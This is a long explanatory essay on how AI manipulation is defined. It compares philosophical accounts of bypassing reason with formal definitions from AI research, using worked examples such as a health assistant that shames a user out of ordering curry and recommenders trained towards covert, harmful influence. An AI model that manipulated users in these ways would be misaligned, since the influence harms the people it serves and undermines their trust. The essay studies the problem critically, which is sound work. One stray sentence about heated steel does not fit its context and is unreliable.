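# Formal Definitions of AI Manipulation and the Philosophical Idea of Bypassing Reason

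## What a definition of manipulation must sort, and how to test one

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that most writers distinguish from both honest argument and force. In everyday speech, the word implies blame. Philosophers have proposed definitions since at least 1978, and AI researchers have more recently added their own because chatbots and recommendation systems now shape what people believe and buy. These definitions conflict, sometimes over ordinary cases.

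Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives such a case. A digital health assistant looks through its user's recent purchases and outputs the line "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." Suppose the user has high blood pressure and is about to order a curry, and the line will steer her towards a salad. The assistant is the influencer, the person or system that exerts an influence, and she is the target. If the assistant instead displayed the curry's salt content beside the limit her doctor set, that would be rational persuasion, which works by giving the target reasons and evidence she can assess. If it locked her out of her medical records until she gave up the curry, that would be coercion, which uses force or threat to leave the target no acceptable alternative. The shaming line is neither, because it contains no fact about the curry and leaves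 her free to order it. Many people would call it manipulation, but Klenk offers it as an open case that nobody can classify without reliable criteria.

A definition of manipulation should not cover everything between argument and force. Dressing up for a job interview is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, but hardly anyone thinks it manipulates the interviewer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with ten things that a character called Irving might do to another, Tonya, after his arguments fail. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, nag her, make her feel guilty, make her doubt her own judgement, or threaten to sulk. A good definition must count most of these tactics as manipulation, exclude dressing up for an interview, and give a reason for the difference.

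A developer who trains a model not to manipulate, or who monitors its outputs for manipulation, needs a rule for which outputs count as manipulative. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, and measures against manipulation will likely also curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications.

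A definition of manipulation can't rely on how much a system changes people's beliefs. In one experiment, three-turn conversations with GPT-4 lowered 2,190 participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.5 percentage points. A published excerpt consists of arguments about the strength of heated steel. In another experiment, 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of slanted AI suggestions. Their beliefs shifted by 13 points, and fewer than 30% of them detected the slant. The effects are similar in size, and the reasons for judging them differently lie in how they were produced.

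Philosophers ask two questions about manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls identification (which influences are manipulative?) and evaluation (when and why is manipulation wrong?). The answer to the first limits the possible answers to the second. Anyone who defines manipulation as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong, must condemn every appeal to feeling. The definition also matters in medicine, where many ethicists hold that a patient's consent is invalid if someone manipulated her into giving it. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% fatality rate, so a surgeon who deliberately picks the first wording needs to know whether that is manipulation.

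Most philosophers prefer to define manipulation without assuming that it is wrong. Allen Wood, for example, argues that moral argument should start from objective facts about a situation that give reasons for condemning it, and that defining manipulation as wrongful influence provides no such facts.

### Four axes

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier definitions and found that they vary along four axes. The researchers were interested in manipulation that a system might engage in without its designers intending it.

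- Incentives: a system has an incentive to change a person if doing so can raise the reward that it receives in training.
- Intent: a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective.
- Covertness: an influence is covert to the degree that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: an influence is harmful to the extent that it leaves the person worse off.

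A video recommender that its owner trains to maximise viewing time can illustrate all four. People who have already spent hours on something tend to continue, so the training could create an incentive to lead users into long series. If the system reliably selects videos for that effect, one might speak of intent. The influence may be covert, because the user may have no idea why the next episode appeared, and it may be harmful, because the user may regret spending the evening that way.

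In Carroll and colleagues' analysis, no single axis settles whether something is manipulation. Incentives, which engineers often trace with causal diagrams, are one such axis. A system can have an incentive to manipulate but never act on it because it lacks the data or training. A newly initialised network with random outputs could also, with a tiny probability, behave in a maximally manipulative way without any incentive to do so. Even so, Carroll and colleagues expect a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice to come from training incentives, so designers have good reason to study incentives whether or not the definition mentions them.

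Including intent in a definition of manipulation causes problems, but so does leaving it out. Several formal tests of intent exist, but researchers do not agree on how to measure it or how much of it manipulation would require. Without intent, however, the definition counts accidents as manipulation. For example, a system trying out actions during training might once produce an output that is covert, harmful and rewarded. Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat too lax to call that manipulation, since the system does not consistently behave that way.

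Defining manipulation by harm requires value judgments. To say that a news feed harmed a reader by changing her politics, one must say how her politics would have developed without it, and "without it" could mean a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's or none. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Under that rule, a system that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster would count as manipulative, though its whole purpose is to change what pupils believe.

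Covertness is the axis that Carroll and colleagues come closest to requiring. They argue that a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if she meaningfully assents to it and coerced if she does not, so manipulation needs some lack of awareness. The health assistant's shaming line seems to fit neither category. The user sees what the line is for and does not agree to being shamed, so by their argument she is being coerced. Yet she can still order the curry, and on the account of coercion that Carroll and colleagues report, a coercer leaves the target only one acceptable choice. They also leave open what a person must be unaware of: how the system decides, how its developer trained it, or that a system is operating at all.

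A definition can combine axes. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, adopt a definition on which a system manipulates if it behaves as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person "intentionally and covertly". This definition requires three of the axes together and leaves out harm. The authors also warn that covertness is an imperfect guide, because the target of a guilt trip often notices it.

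### A definition for language agents

Two years before the survey of the four axes, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, had proposed a definition for one class of system. A language agent, in their usage, is a machine-learning system that acts only by producing text. Its communication is manipulative if both of these conditions hold:

1. The human registers something from the agent.
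2. The human responds in a way that (a) benefits the agent and (b) results from at least one of three causes:
   - the communication bypassed the human's rational deliberation;
   - the human adopted a faulty mental state;
   - the agent put the human under pressure, by attaching a cost to not doing what it says.

The benefit clause comes from engineering. On this definition, an agent benefits when the human's response lowers its loss or raises its reward, or alternatively when the response serves whatever objective the trained model turns out to pursue in situations unlike its training. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the clause is not standard for human manipulators, whose benefit is often hard to identify. They include it to separate manipulation from error. A chatbot that gives the wrong closing time for a shop, and gains nothing from the customer's wasted trip, has made a mistake.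 The distinction is useful because a designer can do something about behaviour that the objective rewards, while mistakes have many causes, including chance. Carroll and colleagues reply that the objective alone will often not reveal the problem, because a model can also learn manipulative behaviour by imitating manipulative text in its training data. The data therefore has to be examined as well.

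Philosophers supplied the three causes. Kenton and colleagues trace the idea that manipulation bypasses rational deliberation to Joseph Raz in 1986, though what counts as bypassing has long been disputed. The idea of a faulty mental state comes from Robert Noggle, who in 1996 described manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them, as when a belief is false or an emotion does not suit the situation. Anne Barnhill added in 2014 that the fault is typically not in the target's interest, but Kenton and colleagues did not adopt this qualification. Pressure comes from accounts like that of Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. In their 1986 example, a patient is not convinced that a drug is best for him but takes it because his doctor would be upset if he refused.

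Each idea alone misses some cases of manipulation. Charm and emotional blackmail need not create a faulty mental state, and many tricks involve no pressure. Kenton and colleagues therefore joined the three ideas with "or", as Joel Rudinow had done with deception and pressure in 1978.

They left out intent, partly because it is hard to ascribe to AI systems and partly because the philosopher Marcia Baron had argued that even human manipulators need not be aware that they intend to manipulate. They also left out any requirement that the target be worse off and any verdict on whether manipulation is wrong, because they wanted to notice the behaviour before judging it.

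The health assistant example shows how much the definition depends on the benefit clause. Suppose the developer rewards the assistant for every salty meal a user cancels. The user reads the line, feels far more shame than ordering a curry warrants, and cancels. Every condition holds, so the line is manipulative. Now suppose the developer rewards the assistant only for accurate answers to questions about nutrition. The words, the shame and the cancelled order are the same, but her response brings the assistant no reward, so the definition no longer covers the case. Someone concerned with what happened to the user will find that odd, though an engineer looking for objectives to repair may not.

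Kenton and colleagues worried that their own definition might be too broad. Graphic pictures of the damage done by smoking may well bypass deliberation, but it is not obvious that they manipulate anyone. The definition might also cover a story that plays on the emotions, a joke that briefly sets up a false belief, or a film with a plot twist. They suggested that some of these would drop out if the agent made clear that it was providing entertainment. They accepted the rest because, as in security work, they would rather know about too many behaviours than too few, and they conceded that the definition may be "too wide-ranging". Klenk goes further, judging that it counts too many phenomena as manipulation and that designers who work to such a definition may face too many requirements.

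### Testing by cases

These arguments follow a general method that philosophers use for definitions. A condition is necessary for manipulation if every instance of manipulation meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is manipulation. A traditional definition offers conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. To test a definition, a critic describes a case about which people already have a firm opinion and checks whether the definition's implication matches that opinion.

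A definition can fail the comparison by giving a false positive, where it counts legitimate influence as manipulation and so its conditions are not sufficient, or a false negative, where it excludes real manipulation and so at least one condition is not necessary. Klenk tests the view that manipulation is hidden influence. Many everyday decisions arise from mental processes that people never notice, and plenty of those processes seem legitimate, so the view gives false positives. For a false negative, he borrows Barnhill's example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh baking. Buyers may know exactly what the smell is for and still be manipulated. Klenk adds the example of a subscription that takes one click to start and an exhausting afternoon to cancel, a difficulty its victims clearly notice.

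The form of a definition is a clue to where it may fail. Adding a condition with "and" narrows the definition, which can remove false positives but create false negatives. Adding an alternative with "or" widens it, which can create false positives. Kenton and colleagues' three causes are alternatives, so a counterexample to any of them is probably a counterexample to the whole definition unless the benefit clause excludes it. Klenk also raises a practical problem with alternatives. A disclaimer may help against hidden influence but do nothing against pressure, so a company that called its system non-manipulative would have to say which kind of manipulation it meant.

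A counterexample is weaker when people are less sure of the judgement behind it. People disagree about whether some of Irving's ten tactics are manipulative, and the answer can depend on the details of the case. If Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, perhaps making her feel guilty about it is not manipulation. A successful theory might also give people reason to change their minds about a case. So when a definition conflicts with a judgement, one of them has to be revised, and deciding which takes further argument.

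Some philosophers doubt that any definition could pass. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" is connected to many features, such as deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, none of them necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, treats it as a cluster concept with no sharp boundary, where influences resemble the clear examples to a greater or lesser degree. If they are right, every strict definition will have counterexamples, and we can only compare how many errors each one makes and how serious they are. Others doubt that a strict definition is needed. Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose if it picks out the forms that governments ought to regulate. In AI research, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) takes a similarly loose approach, with a taxonomy of emotional manipulation whose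 features need not all be present in any one case.

### Accuracy and use

What makes a definition successful is disputed, and Klenk distinguishes two criteria. Under the narrow criterion, a definition is appropriate if it captures all and only the cases of manipulation, whether or not anybody can use it. The broad criterion also includes the practical and moral effects of adopting the definition.

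The hidden-influence view fails the narrow criterion because it produces both false positives and false negatives. Under the broad criterion, its being fairly easy to apply counts in its favor, but Klenk points to a moral problem. If manipulation must be hidden, then influence stops being manipulation once it is exposed, and the natural remedy is to tell potential victims to be more alert. That shifts the burden from manipulators to their targets.

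Kenton and colleagues' tolerance of false positives makes most sense under the broad criterion. They preferred a broad definition because they feared that a narrower one would miss cases, and they never claimed that a joke with a misleading set-up is manipulation in the ordinary sense. Their choice is easier to defend when a flagged output only goes to a researcher for a second look than when it exposes a company to a fine. Klenk considers it an unresolved question in philosophy how far practical considerations may outweigh accuracy.

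There is a limit to how easy a definition of manipulation can be to apply. A company might try to train a text classifier on examples of manipulation, as companies do for hate speech, but Klenk doubts that this could work reliably from the words alone. "You promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, and you can't tell which without knowing the speaker's motive or the history of the exchange.

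Recent definitions still give different results for cases such as a guilt trip with an obvious purpose. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from that user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as deliberately circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason. The first definition excludes the guilt trip but the second plausibly covers it, so two laboratories using different definitions could read the same transcript and report different amounts of manipulation.

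### Belief and choice in numbers

Formal work on influence often describes the target as someone who holds probabilities and pursues utilities. The curry example, with invented figures, is enough to introduce these terms.

Before the assistant displays anything, the user thinks there is a 25% chance that the curry exceeds her salt limit. That is her prior, her probability before new evidence. The assistant then reports that the restaurant's menu carries a salt warning beside the dish. She knows that such warnings appear on 90% of dishes over her limit and on 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 dishes like this one, 250 would be over the limit and 225 of those would carry the warning; 750 would be under it and 75 of those would carry the warning. So 225 of the 300 dishes with a warning are over the limit, and her probability should rise to 75%. That is her posterior, the probability after the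 evidence. Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

P(over | warning) = (0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.75

Utility measures how good an outcome is for her. Suppose the curry has a utility of 10 if it is under the limit and −10 if it is over, and the salad has a utility of 2 either way. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. At her prior, the curry has an expected utility of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−10) = 5, which is more than the salad's 2. At her posterior, the curry's expected utility is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−10) = −5, so she switches to the salad.

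The assistant could also have caused the same switch by making up the warning without checking the menu. Shaming her would have worked if the prospect of shame took 4 points off the curry.

| What the assistant does | Her probability that the curry is over the limit | Expected utility of the curry, as she sees it | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 5 | Curry |
| Reports a real warning | 75% | −5 | Salad (2) |
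| Invents a warning | 75% | −5 | Salad (2) |
| Shames her | 25% | 1 | Salad (2) |

Her posterior is the same whether the warning is real or invented, so a definition based only on her beliefs and her choice could not distinguish honest evidence from a lie. A welfare measure, a number for how well off she is, does distinguish them here. With a real warning, she avoids an option worth −5 and gets one worth 2, a gain of 7. An invented warning is no evidence about the curry, whose chance of being too salty is still 25%, so she gives up an option worth 5 for one worth 2 and loses 3. She also loses 3 if she is shamed into the same choice. But these figures are averages over what might be in the dish. If this particular curry was over the limit, both the lie and the shaming left her 12 points better off, with 2 instead of −10.

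## What philosophers mean by bypassing reason, and what they put in its place

The curry figures covered what the user believed, what she chose and how well off she was on average. Most philosophers instead look for manipulation in how an influence acts on the target's reasoning. Lawrence Stern described manipulation as subverting or bypassing a person's rational or moral capacities. Cohen (2025) writes in *An Elusive Concept* that some version of this description seems to be the most popular account of what sets manipulation apart. An influence bypasses reason if it never engages the target's capacity to weigh reasons, and subverts reason if it engages that capacity but makes it work badly.

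Together the two verbs cover a wide range of tactics. For example, a seller can name a high asking price so that the buyer offers more, or a neighbour can do someone a small favour in order to ask for a much larger one later. But problems arise when bypassing alone is used to define manipulation.

### The bypassing dilemma

Robert Noggle, who wrote the entry on manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents the problem as a dilemma. Suppose a subliminal message could make people buy Coke without thinking about whether they wanted it, as popular legend has it. That would clearly be manipulation, and it would literally bypass reason. So would hypnosis and conditioning, if they were as powerful as people imagine. But this literal reading excludes most everyday manipulation, including all ten of Irving's tactics. When Irving makes Tonya feel guilty, she still deliberates about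 what to do, and her guilt is one of the things she considers. A customer who has just been flattered can still compare prices.

On a looser reading, any non-rational influence bypasses reason. That includes guilt and flattery, but also a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, shown to a smoker who already knows the statistics, and an appeal to the Golden Rule that asks someone to imagine being on the receiving end. Cohen adds the smile people give a clerk when they reach his desk. Dressing up for an interview counts too, because a suit worn on one day is hardly evidence of what the candidate is like on other days. Yet Cohen points out that a candidate who wore whatever he felt like would be silly and possibly disrespectful.

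One response is to count emotion as part of reason, which some philosophers favour on other grounds. Fear of lung cancer suits the facts about smoking, so a picture that produces this fear could be rational persuasion and would no longer be wrongly counted as manipulation. But a guilt trip also appeals to emotion, so anyone who takes this view has to explain why the picture is rational persuasion and the guilt trip is not. The idea of bypassing reason was meant to answer much the same question. Another response is to accept that the interview suit is manipulation but call it harmless. The encyclopedia entry replies that this only moves the problem, because we would then want to know what separates harmless manipulation from the other kind.

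Defenders of bypassing can look for a reading between the two, most obviously that manipulation is influence the target doesn't consciously notice. But that turns bypassing into a covertness account, which has trouble explaining how a guilt trip can be manipulative even when the target sees it coming. The entry claims only that the obvious readings fail, not that no workable reading exists.

The dilemma also applies to the definition that Kenton and colleagues wrote for language agents, in which bypassing deliberation is one of three alternative causes. Read loosely, that clause is as broad as they feared, but read literally, it hardly ever applies, and nearly all the cases the definition covers fall under the clauses about faulty mental states and pressure.

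### Damage to reasoning

Several philosophers have kept the idea that manipulation works against reason but dropped the claim that it bypasses reason. Jason Hanna suggested in 2015 that manipulation, or at least certain types of it, uses non-rational means that worsen the target's deliberation. On this account, the picture of a lung on a cigarette packet need not be manipulative. A smoker who knows the statistics but never dwells on them may deliberate better after seeing it, because she finally gives the danger its due weight.

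In 2018, Moti Gorin dropped the requirement that manipulation use non-rational means. He defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, which it can do without bypassing or subverting the target's rationality. An influence tracks reasons if it would change when the target's actual reasons changed. Two shop assistants, for example, sell extended warranties. Ann recommends the warranty for a washing machine that often breaks down and advises against it for a kettle that costs less than the warranty. Bob earns a commission and recommends it with everything. A customer buying the unreliable washing machine hears the same words from both and is equally well served. But Bob would have given her the same advice about a machine that never broke, so his advice does not track her reasons.

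Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Gorin's account of persuasion that goes well. The influencer's motives rest on reasons that she believes support the behaviour, her means point to those reasons, and the target acts on them. In manipulation, one of these elements is missing. In Bob's case it is the motive, and the next section examines the same gap in one of Gorin's own cases, Election.

The account seems to imply that ordinary advertising is manipulative. A poster listing a drug's real benefits has the same text for every passer-by, whatever their reasons. A defender can answer that the influence includes the poster's effect on readers as well as its text. Someone without the illness reads the accurate list, sees no reason to buy the drug and walks on. The poster moves only people who have a reason to buy, as tracking requires.

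In Massimo Renzo's 2025 version, a manipulator interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The manipulator exploits her rational faculties, which stay in use throughout. A case from Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, shows why the account needs to include acting for the wrong reason. A patient stubbornly refuses heart medicine that would greatly reduce his risk of another heart attack. A nurse asks him flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg, and he smiles and takes it. Barnhill calls this manipulation. It wouldn't count as manipulation under a test based only on what the patient did, since he had excellent reason to take the medicine. It does count under Renzo's account, because he acted on the flirtation instead.

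The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that all of these accounts need to specify which reasons count, since reasons can be objective or subjective, moral or prudential. In another of Barnhill's cases, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Over a weekend, her father repeatedly tells her that she did wrong and should return the money, until she feels so guilty that she does. Barnhill does not regard this as manipulation, and she is plainly right if the relevant reasons are moral, because the father helped Janice respond to them. But if they are prudential, he may have talked her out of money she could have kept.

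A sensible reply is to ask what Janice has most reason to do, all things considered. Answering that requires a view of how moral reasons weigh against self-interest, and philosophers have never agreed on one. The designer of a formal definition has to settle the matter when choosing a utility function. If Janice's utility function included only her income and her liberty, a test based on it would flag her father as manipulative.

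### Trickery, and whose standard counts

Trickery accounts are more specific about the damage: a manipulator tries to make the target adopt something faulty. Claudia Mills (1995) identifies the faulty thing as a reason. In her view, a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Barnhill objects that a seller who bakes cookies before an open house is not offering anyone a reason to buy the house.

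Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, had a similar complaint, and widened the account to meet it. He compared belief, desire and emotion to levers inside a person, each with an ideal setting:

- Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the ones that are relevant to her situation.
- Desires should match what she believes she has most reason to do.
- Emotions should be appropriate, and should make things stand out only as much as they matter.

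Acting manipulatively means trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting, or further away than it already is. Suppose Jill is worried about layoffs at work. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit over the holidays, he reminds her of the layoffs, hoping that anxiety will make her give in. On this account, Jack has acted manipulatively even though he hasn't lied, because he has made an irrelevant worry more prominent in her mind.

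Noggle judges an influence by its intended direction and treats no technique as manipulative in itself. Someone who describes a famine in vivid detail, so that a listener gives the suffering the weight it deserves, uses emotion to move the lever towards its ideal. An emotional appeal is manipulative if it aims at an emotion that is excessive or misplaced, which answers the question left open by the bypassing dilemma.

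Noggle considered three standards for judging what is excessive, namely an objective standard, the target's own and the influencer's, and chose the influencer's. One of his reasons was the parallel with lying, since a person who asserts what she believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. His other reason was that a rule against manipulation makes little sense if people cannot tell when they are breaking it. Hanna instead favours an objective standard.

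To apply the influencer's standard, suppose Smith thinks that Jones's situation calls for anger of 3 on a scale of 10, and that Jones is currently at 1. If Smith makes a remark that he expects to bring Jones to 3, he is offering counsel. If he expects it to bring Jones to 8, he is manipulating Jones, because Jones would end up 5 points from Smith's ideal instead of 2. All of these numbers are Smith's private judgments. Noggle conceded that they are very difficult to find out in practice, and concluded that guilt about one's own manipulation would work better than a system of blame or punishment.

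Both standards face awkward cases. A sincere racist who stirs up fears that he considers warranted does not manipulate anyone by the influencer's standard. Noggle accepts this, arguing that such a man may well be worse than a manipulator who only pretends to be racist, and that someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is likewise not lying. Noggle reports that Gillian Brock offered him the case of a sincere advertiser as a counterexample. I think most people who have met a skilled and sincere salesman will see why he might count as manipulative.

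A variation on *Othello* in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) poses a problem for the objective standard. In the play, Iago convinces Othello that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful, though Iago knows that she has not. In the variation, she really has been unfaithful, but Iago doesn't know it. Othello's belief is now true, so it meets a standard that requires only truth, but he could still complain about how he came to hold it. A defender of objective standards can reply that a misplaced handkerchief is poor evidence of an affair, so the belief is unjustified even though it is true. This reply works, but it requires adding norms of evidence to the standard.

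Barnhill later decided that ordinary usage of "manipulation" is inconsistent about whose standard applies. Her earlier draft used the manipulator's standard and focused on a different problem with Noggle's account. She imagines two advisers who want a president to approve harsh policies. One flatters his image of himself as a tough decision-maker, and the other tells him that looking tough will get him re-elected. Both may lead him to fall short of some ideal, the second because a president should not give his own career that much weight. Only the flattery seems to her to be manipulation, so she adds that the shortfall must be of a kind that is typically not in the target's interest. Because she says "typically", her definition still covers the nurse's flirtation. The patient benefited from yielding to it, but yielding to flirtation is not usually a good way to make medical decisions.

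To apply the influencer's standard to an AI system, we have to decide whether a machine regards any emotion as fitting, which depends on the wider dispute over machine intent. The objective standard avoids that question, but someone must specify which facts are relevant and which emotions are appropriate. Noggle doubted in 1996 that this could be done, and noted that the problem of relevance had long troubled AI researchers.

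Another objection is that people can be manipulated through appropriate emotions. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a politician who makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents into public anger, which he expects to put off undecided voters. Their anger is reasonable, so on Noggle's account he has moved no lever away from its ideal, yet he seems to be manipulating them. Radim Belohrad's *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2019) defends Noggle's account against a related challenge from Gorin, and argues that manipulation always involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. On that view, the politician's fault is that he conceals his intentions. Klenk warns that this kind of repair can become circular. If the targets' only mistake is acting on an insincere influence, then manipulating people means trying to make them break a rule against being manipulated.

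### The Mistake Account and weakness of will

Open pressure is even harder for trickery accounts to explain. In Klenk's example, Mark, a horrible cook, tells his wife Carola, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." Carola need not believe anything false, and her alarm is appropriate. One can add pressure to the definition as an alternative to trickery, as Kenton and colleagues did, but that doesn't explain why both are forms of manipulation.

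Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) proposes the Mistake Account, according to which manipulation is influence that operates by introducing a mistake. The mistake is a faulty belief, desire or emotion in trickery, and weakness of will, or akrasia, in pressure. Akrasia is choosing one thing while judging that another would be better. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) lists a child who nags his parents for an ice cream among everyday examples of manipulation. Suppose the father thinks he ought to refuse, but buys it at the tenth request because he badly wants the noise to stop. None of his beliefs are faulty, but he makes the mistake of choosing against his own judgement.

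Pressure may not really work this way. Suppose instead that the father considers the matter calmly, decides that one ice cream does little harm and that a quiet afternoon is worth the money, and buys it. The child nagged just as hard, and it still looks like manipulation, but the father's will was not weak. The health assistant's shaming line is similar. In the invented figures, the prospect of shame made the curry worth less to the user than the salad, so she picked the best option available to her when she switched. Weakness of will cannot occur in a model where people always maximise expected utility. If a designer put the Mistake Account into such a model, pressure would count as manipulation only if it worked through a faulty belief or emotion.

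That exception gives Noggle a reply in the shaming case. If ordering a curry does not warrant much shame, the assistant induced an excessive emotion, and the trickery half of the account applies. For the calm father, a defender would have to say that the child did not manipulate him and only made refusing less attractive, as a hard bargainer might. I find that reply consistent but uncomfortable, because the same nagging then counts as manipulation with one parent and only as bargaining with another. Noggle himself writes in the encyclopedia entry that it remains to be seen whether the claim about weakness of will is convincing, and he refers readers to Cohen's criticism of it.

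### Manipulation as carelessness

All the accounts so far describe what the manipulator does to the target's reasoning. On Klenk's account, by contrast, a manipulator picks a method because it is effective and is indifferent to whether it reveals reasons to the target. Klenk compares this with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a bullshitter talks without regard for the truth, while a liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it.

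Klenk tests the idea with the example of a school cafeteria manager. The manager knows that children take more of whatever he puts in certain places, so he puts the healthy food there. He doesn't want the children to hold a false belief or make an unreasonable choice, so it is hard to explain on a trickery account what he is doing wrong. On Klenk's account, he manipulates the children because he chose his method of getting them to eat salad without regard to whether they see any reason to eat it.

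Klenk also states the account more formally. An influencer acts manipulatively if at least one of these conditions fails:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
2. If the influencer chose a given method, that method would reveal reasons to the target.

Read strictly, these conditions class some people as manipulative whom Klenk surely does not mean to include. A conscientious teacher might give an explanation that a pupil cannot follow. Her method revealed nothing to him and she did not choose another, so she meets neither condition. Elsewhere in the paper, Klenk describes the non-manipulative influencer as someone who attempts to pick a method that reveals reasons, which the teacher did. That wording is the better guide, and the difference shows how easily restating a definition as conditionals can change which cases it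 covers.

Klenk takes revealing a reason to mean helping someone to act on a reason because she recognises it, and he suggests that "helping" means making this more likely. A display of emotion can do that as well as an argument can, so his account is less restrictive about emotion than it first appears. He admits that the notion of revealing a reason needs more work.

The interview suit is a problem for Klenk's account too. A candidate wears it because suits make a good impression, and he would wear it whether or not it revealed anything to the interviewer, so he seems to be manipulating her. Klenk could reply that the suit does reveal something, namely that the candidate knows what the occasion calls for. His account also allows a more general answer, because it separates whether someone manipulates from whether doing so is wrong. He writes that lovers may legitimately manipulate each other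 and that parents often manipulate young children. Manipulation is wrong, on his account, where the norms of a situation call for persuasion. According to the encyclopedia entry, this move would only shift the problem, but Klenk at least indicates that we should look for the answer in those norms.

It is easier to look for carelessness in a machine than for a plan to mislead. Klenk allows that people can manipulate without intending to, and he thinks the conditional form of his account suits causal models. An investigator could give an influencer a choice between a method that reveals reasons and one that does not, and observe which it chooses. But counting carelessness as manipulation may make the account too broad for software. A recommender rewarded only for clicks is indifferent by design to whether anything it shows reveals a reason, so nearly everything it recommends would count as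 manipulation.

### A concept without a definition

Cohen suspects that manipulation has no definition, because proposed accounts have met so many counterexamples like these. He does not think the counterexamples refute the accounts, since we should expect some vagueness in any account of a social phenomenon. Ackerman called the concept combinatorially vague, because no sharp line separates the combinations of features that amount to manipulation from those that don't. Barnhill counts sixteen such features in Ackerman's paper, including influence itself. They range from shrewdness, subtlety and ulterior motives to making it awkward for the target to say no.

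Cohen's version adds something to hold the cluster together. To see an influence as manipulation, he argues, is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. How well that metaphor fits depends on six features:

- The influencer means to influence the target in this mechanical way.
- The influencer gets into the target's head.
- The influence exploits psychological vulnerabilities.
- It is not transparent.
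- It has effects that the target does not want.
- It departs from what people would expect in the situation.

Many of these features come in degrees.

In Cohen's description of an ordinary morning, a small girl refuses to change out of her pyjamas, and her parent tells her that dressing faster than he does will show she is truly a grown-up. A developer who gave one point per feature might award this 4 out of 6, because the parent works her like a mechanism, gets into her head, plays on her wish to be older, and does not explain what he is doing. The other two points are missing because the effect is harmless and people expect this of parents. In Barnhill's example of a guilt trip, a father who wants his adult daughter to save her money tells her all weekend that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes to Brazil, and she cancels the trip. He also scores 4. Compared with the first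 parent, he loses the point for concealment, because his daughter may see exactly what he is doing, and gains one for an effect that she did not want.

The totals are equal, though most people would probably be surer that the guilt trip is manipulation. Weighting the features could separate the two cases. But if Ackerman is right, no set of weights with a cut-off will reproduce the concept, because the concept has no sharp boundary. If so, nobody can discover where manipulation begins by writing a formal definition. Two developers who set the cut-off at 4 and 5 may agree on every fact, and neither learns much from a yes-or-no verdict on a case near the cut-off.

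Critics can fairly object that the cluster view is hard to test because it can absorb every awkward case. Barnhill jokes in her draft that when her audience raises seventeen counterexamples to her own account, she will answer that manipulation is a combinatorially vague concept. The best reply is that Cohen's list implies a rough prediction. People should agree about cases that have most of the features to a high degree, and should become less certain and more divided as the features become fewer or weaker. If people were just as certain and united about cases in the middle of the range, that would count against the cluster view.

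Philosophers still disagree. The *Journal of Practical Ethics* scheduled four articles by Noggle and Cohen, in which each responds to the other, for September 2026. De Marco and Davies announced in *Manipulation* that four more philosophers would comment in March 2027. Barnhill suggested in 2022 that much applied work does not need to wait for the outcome. One can identify the feature of an influence that prompts the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. People who test AI systems would then report falsehood, pressure and concealment separately instead of adding them up.

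## A sound argument from a system that profits from it

An influence can arouse suspicion because the influencer profits from it, even if it involves no falsehood, pressure or concealment. Suppose an assistant compares energy tariffs, and suppliers pay it £40 whenever a user switches. One user buys 3,000 units of electricity a year at 29p each. Another supplier charges 25p, with the same standing charge and no fee for switching. The assistant shows the calculation, 3,000 × 4p = £120 saved a year, and states its commission underneath. The user checks the figures against her last bill and switches.

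She had a true and relevant reason that she could assess, so this is rational persuasion. A definition that calls it manipulation gives a false positive, and definitions based on incentives are especially likely to do so.

### From message to commission

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) analyse incentives with causal influence diagrams. These diagrams consist of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. A decision node stands for what the system chooses, a utility node for the reward it tries to maximise, and structure nodes for the other relevant variables. An arrow means one thing directly affects another, and an arrow into the decision node shows what the system can observe when it chooses.

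In the tariff case, the main path runs from the assistant's message to the user's belief about the saving, then to her purchase, and then to the commission. Arrows also run from the tariff prices and her yearly consumption to the message, because the assistant has access to both.

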